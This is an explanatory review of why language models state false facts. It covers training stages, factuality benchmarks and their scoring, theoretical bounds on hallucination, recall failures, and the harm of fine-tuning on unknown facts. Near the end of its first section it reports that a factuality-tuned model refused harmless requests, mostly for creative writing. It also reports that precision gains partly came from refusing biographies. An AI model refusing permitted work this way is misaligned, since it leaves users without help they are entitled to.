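# Fine-tuning language models for factual accuracy: its limits and its cost to creative generation

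## How chat models are trained and how their factual errors are counted

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. A chat model is a large language model that a developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chat models write fluently whether or not they have the facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title and year, and none got either right.

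These answers are confabulations, meaning fluent, confident statements that are false or have no basis in what the model has learned or what its user supplied. Most of the literature uses the term "hallucination", but definitions vary. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies it to anything incorrect, contradictory or fabricated, while *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) limits it to output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. "Confabulation" comes from the study of human cognition, and Lamba and colleagues offer the comparison with humans only as an analogy.

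### The stages of training

In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the text. Pretraining determines most of what a model can state correctly. The Allen Institute for AI has published every step of training for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics, code and question answering. For the larger model, these two stages and a short one on long documents took about 47 days, and everything after them took about nine.

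A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers to example prompts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that this stage can change when the model answers, how much detail it gives and how sure it sounds. Supervised fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, because a model needs many exposures to learn a fact reliably and the fine-tuning set is comparatively small.

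Preference training works from comparisons. In the older recipe, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays out, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer then optimizes the chat model against those predictions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, give its loss for a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, which simplifies to:

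$$L = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\rho(y_r)}{\rho(y_c)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The parameter $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy. Preference training can change which statements a model tends to make, among those it is able to make. The formula has no term for truth, so training favors true statements only if the people or programs choosing between answers did.

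In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and judges each by its reward relative to the others (*WildTrace*, 2026). Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. If all four are equally bad, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. It can make a model's better statements more frequent, with "better" defined by the reward.

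The later stages also affect how much probability a model assigns to its wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after this further training. The pretrained Mistral-7B gave 97 wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%, and the chat version gave 1,366. Part of the increase comes from the chat format, but the difference was still large (63 versus 864) in a separate comparison that gave both versions bare prompts.

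A program can often check an answer in mathematics or code, which makes the reward easy to define. There is no such check for a page of biography, so factuality training relies on automatic methods of counting errors. Researchers often use the same methods to grade the result, so what the methods count affects both training and evaluation.

### What is and is not a confabulation

In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, and the model replies that the shop is known for its unique collection of novels. This is a clear factual error. The training data doesn't support the statement, and readers can't tell from its tone that it is false.

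A lie, unlike a confabulation, requires a speaker who believes the statement is false and intends to deceive. Both are hard to establish for a language model. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) noted in *TruthfulQA* that interpretability research at the time offered no systematic way to decide whether a model "really knows" an answer. Calling a statement a confabulation leaves open whether the model intended to deceive.

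Outdated facts are harder to classify. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which, after the 2024 Paris Games, names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is false, so it strictly meets the definition and a fact-checker will mark it wrong, but the model has invented nothing, since its training data support the answer. Correcting it requires newer information, which teaching the model to be more cautious about what it knows would not supply.

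Models also pick up popular misconceptions from their training data. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. The largest GPT-3 model they tested stated that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A smaller version gave the true but uninformative answer that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

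Invented detail in fiction is not a factual error, because the writer of a story isn't claiming that its events happened. The practical difficulty is that a model has to invent freely for some prompts and not at all for others, and the prompt may be the only sign of which the user wants.

All of this concerns factuality, which is whether a statement agrees with the world. Faithfulness is whether it agrees with a supplied source, true or not, and the two can conflict. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a user gives a model a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is factual but unfaithful. The user had asked for the faithful answer, Mars, even though it is false.

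### Grading short answers

The simplest way to count errors is to ask questions that have one short answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and two people had to arrive at that answer independently. At least one of four OpenAI models also had to answer the question incorrectly while it was being written.

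A grading model then marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "I don't know" is not attempted. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect, because a reply that contradicts the correct answer is marked incorrect even if the contradiction is hedged.

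The "not attempted" grade matters because plain accuracy scores both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance as zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring rewards guessing. Even with three grades, a model's score depends heavily on how one combines them. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and left 1.0% unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and left 35.0% unattempted. Wei and colleagues summarize each model with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those attempted. This simplifies to $F = 2c/(1+a)$, where $c$ is the share correct and $a$ the share attempted. GPT-4o scores higher on this measure, 38.4 to 35.0.

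But the F-score still rewards some guessing, as the paper acknowledges. The formula implies that attempting one more question raises $F$ whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so a model at 38 gains from a guess with a one-in-five chance. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and $-p$ for an error. With $p = 9$, guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. With $p = 1$, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2. This reverses their F-score ranking, so which model is "more factual" depends on how bad one thinks a wrong answer is.

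*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 cleaned questions because some of the reference answers were wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a newer test of short questions about facts that users care about and Wikipedia supports.

The older TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. Its 817 questions target popular misconceptions. The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. "No comment" counts as truthful, so Lin and colleagues also graded whether answers were informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative. Bang and colleagues consider the test saturated because its questions are now in training data, and they report that some of its reference answers are wrong.

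### Counting claims in long answers

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of statements, and a single grade would hide that some are true and others false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split an answer into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information, and check each claim against a knowledge source. An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that the source supports. They applied this to biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. Human checkers gave ChatGPT 58% on average, and its precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. The average excludes prompts that the model declines to answer.

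SAFE, a 2024 method, extends the idea beyond biographies. It extracts claims in much the same way, rewrites vague ones to stand alone, drops those it classifies as irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for evidence. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), it issues five queries per claim and relies on the short snippets in the search results, which can lack the context needed to check the claim.

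Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticized earlier methods for extracting everything, including opinions, similes and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could in principle confirm or refute. It reads the neighboring sentences to resolve pronouns and uses each claim as a search query that returns up to ten results. Human raters preferred its claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time.

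VeriScore counts a claim as "unsupported" if search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 extracted claims against search results, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and was inconclusive for the rest. Precision on such a measure is the share of claims for which the search found good supporting evidence, and the share that is true may well be higher.

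If a short biography makes 20 claims and the evidence supports 14 of them, its precision is 14/20, or 0.70, and its detail level, the number of supported claims, is 14. Suppose it is cut to its five safest claims, perhaps the person's name, nationality, profession and two famous works. If all five hold up, precision rises to 1.00 and the detail level falls to 5. The shorter version contains no errors, but it omits nine true claims. Scoring by precision alone would favor the shorter version, while scoring by detail level alone would let a model add claims indefinitely with no penalty for false ones.

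VeriScore combines precision and detail into one score. It measures detail as recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target $K$ and capped at 1, and then takes the harmonic mean of recall and precision. With $K = 20$ the long biography scores 0.70 and the short one 0.40, but with $K = 5$ they score 0.82 and 1.00, so the ranking depends on $K$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of prompt. Chen and colleagues call this constant "semi-arbitrary" and report precision and detail level separately, which seems the better practice. Even so, a model that answered every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article, an example they give, would score highly on both measures.

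### Two questions about factuality training

Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 chat model on a biography test covering 500 people. The results show how these numbers change during training.

| Olmo 3 7B after | Refusals | Supported claims in total | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
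| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

Precision rose by 21 points, and the model also stopped answering for nearly half the people. The totals imply that unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 after supervised fine-tuning to about 4,500 at the end. If the final model had made as many unsupported claims per biography as before, its 271 biographies would have contained about 5,800. So roughly four-fifths of the drop corresponds to biographies the model no longer writes. The rest may come from better recall, or the people it still writes about may be better known. On a second test, with a wider range of subjects, refusals rose only from 7 to 29 and precision barely changed, from 77.9% to 78.5%.

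Refusing to write about an obscure person can be the right thing to do, but it is different from getting the biography right, and a single score can blur the two. The version of FActScore that Becker and colleagues report counts refusals as fully supported, and on these same outputs it rises from 34.7 to 72.4. The first question is therefore whether training removes confabulation, replaces it with refusals, shorter answers or true but off-topic statements, or moves it to subjects nobody tested. There is reason to ask, because Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one model with five published methods and found almost no significant gain on a common set of tests.

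The second question is what open-ended generation loses when a model becomes more accurate. Open-ended tasks, such as writing stories or generating ideas, have many valid outputs. Factuality scores can hardly detect such a loss in stories, which contain few verifiable claims. Song and colleagues found about 0.03 per sentence in stories, compared with two in biographies. A model could therefore become a much duller storyteller without any change in its precision, so detecting the loss requires separate measures of creative work. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical results in which avoiding invalid output trades off against breadth, the range of valid outputs a model can produce. A fine-tuned model may also simply refuse creative requests. One of the models that Becker and colleagues fine-tuned to stay within its knowledge refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following, and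 most of the 30 were requests for creative writing.

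## What pretraining leaves for fine-tuning to correct

Some of a chat model's false statements repeat errors in its training data, such as the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets, and cleaner data would help with those. But a pretrained model would make false statements even if every sentence it had learned from were true. Kalai and colleagues explain why using pet photographs. With enough examples, a program can learn to label photos "cat" or "dog", but no program could reliably label a new photo with the pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. Similarly, large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but they have no way to work out an obscure person's birthday if it isn't in the training data.

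### Writing valid text and recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into an inequality by comparing text generation with a yes-or-no test, which they name Is-It-Valid. Half of the strings in the test come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test: one looks up the probability that the model gives to a string, and counts a probability above a fixed threshold as the answer "valid". They prove that

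$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong, with the threshold at $1/|E|$.
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid strings and of errors among all plausible strings.
- $\delta$ compares how often strings above the threshold occur in the model's output and in the training text. It is the difference between the two frequencies.

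In the proof, twice the test error equals the fraction of training text that the model rejects plus the fraction of all errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so accepted errors make up a share of the model's output at least as large as the second fraction. When $\delta$ is small, rejected strings make up about as much of the output as of the training text. There are $|V|$ valid strings, and each rejected string has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid rejected strings make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output and the other rejected strings are errors.

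Suppose people ask a model for birthdays that its training data never mention, and leave aside for now the answer "I don't know". Each question has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. The model can do no better than give every date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold, so the model rejects every answer, including the true birthdays, and gets half the test wrong. Nothing is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

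### Facts that appear once

Real training data contain some birthdays and lack others. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already tied the error rate to the share that is missing. They used an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once (singletons) is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. For example, a sample of ten statements about birthdays might include five that give Einstein's, three that give Marie Curie's, and two from obituaries of people who appear nowhere else. The last two are singletons, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern people the sample has not covered.

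A model that imitates the source will write about such people just as often, and almost everything it writes about them will be false because it has no information about them. The singletons only serve to estimate how much is missing, and the model may well have memorized both obituaries.

The 2025 paper extends this result to questions and to data in which some answers are "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

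$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the singleton share, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $N$ is the number of training examples. Take 100 million examples about birthdays, of which 20% are singletons. The term $2/m$ is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the term in $N$ is about 1.5%. If $\delta$ is zero, the model errs on at least 18% of questions drawn from the same source. The paper also proves that some training procedure achieves $\delta = 0$ with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this example, so there is little slack. With only 10,000 examples the term in $N$ is about 90%, and the bound is empty.

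Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 result in simple word-sequence models and in language models that learn from examples in their prompt, and their experiments support it. They varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once, and separately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to part of the training sample.

### Calibration, arbitrary facts and abstention

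The bound weakens as $\delta$ grows, so relying on it requires a reason to expect $\delta$ to be small. $\delta$ measures how far a model is from a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability occur, on average, about that often in real text. Calibration does not require knowledge, since a model that gives every string the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

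Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the rate at which the pretraining loss changes when one scales the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by the same factor. If $\delta$ were not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so $\delta$ must be zero when the loss is at a minimum. Later training has other objectives. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

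Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that miscalibration alone does not let a model avoid confabulating. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces any statement outside its training data. Under the main assumptions of the 2023 paper, a model that innovates also confabulates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data does not help as long as it keeps innovating. This is because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the model cannot distinguish between them when they are unseen, so a new statement is almost certainly false.

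That last assumption is strong. A model that has read a person's years of birth and death can work out roughly how old they were when they died, even if no document states it. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala restrict their result to arbitrary facts and exclude anything that follows from rules, such as arithmetic. They also see no statistical reason why a model would have to invent book and article titles, because publications tend to appear many times in the training data, in catalogs, reference lists and authors' own pages. Models invented such titles anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

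The more general inequality also covers errors caused by a poor model rather than missing data. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

Abstaining is the clearest way for a model to avoid these errors. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and the inequality still holds because the model's output differs so much from its training text that $\delta$ is large. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote its training data, who mostly wrote about things they knew. Fine-tuning can make it abstain more often. The bound therefore describes the errors left for a developer to work on after pretraining, and sets no minimum error rate for the finished chat model.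 Kalai and colleagues attribute the confabulation that remains after fine-tuning largely to tests that reward guessing.

### Whether confabulation is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a different argument to reach a much broader conclusion, that a language model will inevitably hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for every input. They then use results from learning theory to show that no language model can learn every computable function. The underlying idea is a diagonal argument, in which we number all possible models and all questions. We can then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least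 once.

The argument shows that errors exist, but not how often they occur. It also relies on a truth function constructed so that the models fail on it, which has little in common with ordinary facts such as birthdays. According to *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still have a negligible probability of error in use.

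Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The program fails on most inputs in Xu and colleagues' framework because "I don't know" does not match the ground truth, while Kalai and colleagues count that response as valid. Both sides can agree that no model will answer everything correctly, and OpenAI's summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable.

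The reply succeeds if confabulation means a confident false statement, as it does here. Abstention can also make a large difference in practice. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%. But the existence of the database program does not show that a chat model can write freely about the world without confabulating. Separate formal results describe how much breadth a model would lose by avoiding confabulation.

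### Missing knowledge and failed recall

Fine-tuning can usually only teach a model to abstain when asked about facts missing from its pretraining data. It could do more about facts that the model has stored but fails to produce. Researchers have run several experiments to find out how common those facts are.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. It counts a fact as known if the model can answer four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half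 of its gradable answers are correct.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. More than 70% of the facts that GPT-5.2 did not know were recall failures. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, but the share of facts that models encoded but could not recall grew.

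Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once in two tries with about a hundred words of helpful context, but as known only if it succeeds four times out of four with no context. Other results still suggest that the distinction is real. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. The gap between rare and popular facts was also larger for recall than for encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth, but directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of the facts it had encoded.

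All of this is consistent with the statistical bound. Wikipedia is prominent in training data, and other sites repeat many of its facts, whereas a birthday may appear only in one local obituary. Nobody has measured what share of the questions people ask is about each kind of fact.

Researchers can also use a model's internal computations to measure its stored knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Some methods used only the model's output probabilities. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that they trained to predict from the model's internal state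 whether an answer is correct. The probe ranked answers better in every setting, by 40% on average relative to the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked that answer first. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated it.

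This is evidence of recognition, which is easier than recall, and it comes from small models. It was also hard to exploit, since using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the missing correct answers had been added by hand.

Reasoning before answering helps models recall some stored facts, even for questions that need no logical steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. In every comparison, reasoning made it more likely that at least one of the sampled answers was correct, and in some cases it nearly doubled the share of questions with a correct answer.

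To find out why reasoning improves factual recall, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. Extra computation therefore helps regardless of content, although the filler fell short of real reasoning over many attempts. The researchers also extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning over many attempts. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but could after a list of the first nine.

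The intermediate facts a model recalls can themselves be confabulations. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions lead to more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers, which explains part of the difference. Among answers to the same question, the difference was smaller but still present.

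A model may also recall a fact when asked about it directly but fail to use it in answering another question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. A simplified example is "This physicist did not formulate special relativity. Is it Fermi or Einstein?" Separate questions check whether the model knows the relevant fact about each scientist.

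| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Wrong with both profiles supplied | Errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
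| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

Gemini's figures in the last column are high mainly because it had learned both facts for at least 97% of the questions, so few errors could come from missing knowledge. With low thinking, it was wrong on 2% of the questions for which it had learned both facts and 19% of the rest. Missing knowledge still matters, but it does not account for all the errors. Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the others'.

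Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to associations that are frequent in the training data and override the decisive fact, but they could not inspect that data. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest version of this explanation. The questions were designed to make familiar associations compete with the decisive fact, so the results do not show how common such competition is elsewhere.

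*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for plain factual questions. If a corpus mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones, the model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. Even when the model answers wrongly, the correct answer can be among its most probable candidates. The pretrained Qwen3-4B answered 13.1% of one set of questions correctly, but had a correct answer among those candidates for 31.6%. Some of those correct candidates may be lucky guesses.

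Liu and colleagues tried to move such answers to the top with DPO, a form of preference training, using the popular falsehood as the rejected answer. With DPO alone, accuracy on these questions fell to 9.7%, although on a second set it rose from 20.7% to 33.8%. They note that when the correct answer starts with a very low probability, DPO tends to lower the falsehood's probability further without raising that of the correct answer. Combining DPO with ordinary next-token training on the true statements brought accuracy on the first set to 37.7%. They recommend doing this before chat training, because they found pretrained models had more room to improve than chat versions.

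There is also evidence that later training can improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason in the way that best retrieves their stored facts unless prompted to think step by step, and that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can improve this reasoning.

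## Supervised fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning a chat model on correct answers to fix its errors can teach it to make things up if it doesn't already know those answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

According to a report on the talk in The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman pictured a pretrained model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the fine-tuning set includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output what it has stored. If the set includes a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and "Solo" isn't in the graph, the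 model learns to answer even when it has no stored answer. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has stored. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from a larger model's answers, as with the Alpaca instruction data.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorize the answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalize and learn to answer questions without knowing the answers.

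Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, had already put the idea in terms of probability. Let $h$ be something that the person writing the examples knows and the model doesn't. The model's best imitation of that person's text $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing $h$ and then writing as if the guess were knowledge. For example, if a model that imitates film historians gives one director a 60% chance of having made a film and another director 40%, it will name them at those rates, always with a historian's confidence.

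Some of Goldberg's readers were unconvinced. One pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which supervised fine-tuning appeared to reduce hallucination. Another noted that developers usually fine-tune all of a model's parameters, so fine-tuning could add the new fact to the graph. Settling the question required a controlled experiment, including a way to find out what a model knows.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

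Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, with questions generated from the Wikidata database. They asked the model each question using ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer (produced by always picking the most probable next token) and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

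| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Top answer never correct, but some sampled answers are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer ever correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

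Next they built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on questions that were not in those sets. The model could not learn the test answers from the fine-tuning examples, so a drop in accuracy meant that it had become worse at using what it learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the set made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model went on to learn them. After 50 passes it had learned the whole set, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the more accuracy had fallen. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

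$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers the predicted accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

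Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the locations of unfamiliar places, for instance, can make a model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this to support Schulman's view that the model learns a general tendency to answer even when it does not know the answer.

The results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest two simple precautions, stopping training early and filtering out facts the model does not know. According to them, Meta followed a similar policy with its Llama 3 models by matching the instruction data to what the models knew from pretraining. Another way to do this is to train a model on answers it wrote itself.

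However, keeping only the facts a model knows best can lower its accuracy. A model trained only on highly known facts scored 40.5% at its best, compared with 43.6% for one trained only on maybe-known facts. The gap came mostly from maybe-known test questions, on which the first model scored 60.1% and the second 69.9%. Training on maybe-known facts seems to help a model recall others like them.

Filtering does not prevent all forgetting either. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on maybe-known facts and then sorted its knowledge again. Of 34,426 facts that had been highly known, 3,952 dropped to maybe known and 3,192 dropped below that. Some of this change is noise, because the sorting uses random prompts and its results vary slightly between runs. But Li and colleagues retested the original model and concluded that much of the change came from training.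 For Llama 3 8B, only 381 of 34,739 highly known facts dropped below maybe known.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short answers. *Stick to What You Know*, by Becker and colleagues, cites other controlled studies that found the same effect in long answers and in instruction data.

### What a model outputs when it is unsure

Fine-tuning can add errors by making a model worse at facts it knows, and also by changing how it responds to questions it could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the second effect in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

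When a fine-tuning example is unfamiliar, the model has little in its pretrained knowledge that links the question to the answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the best such strategy a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

$L$ is the training loss and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. The guess $P$ is the same for every question, and in supervised fine-tuning it is the mix of answers given for the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

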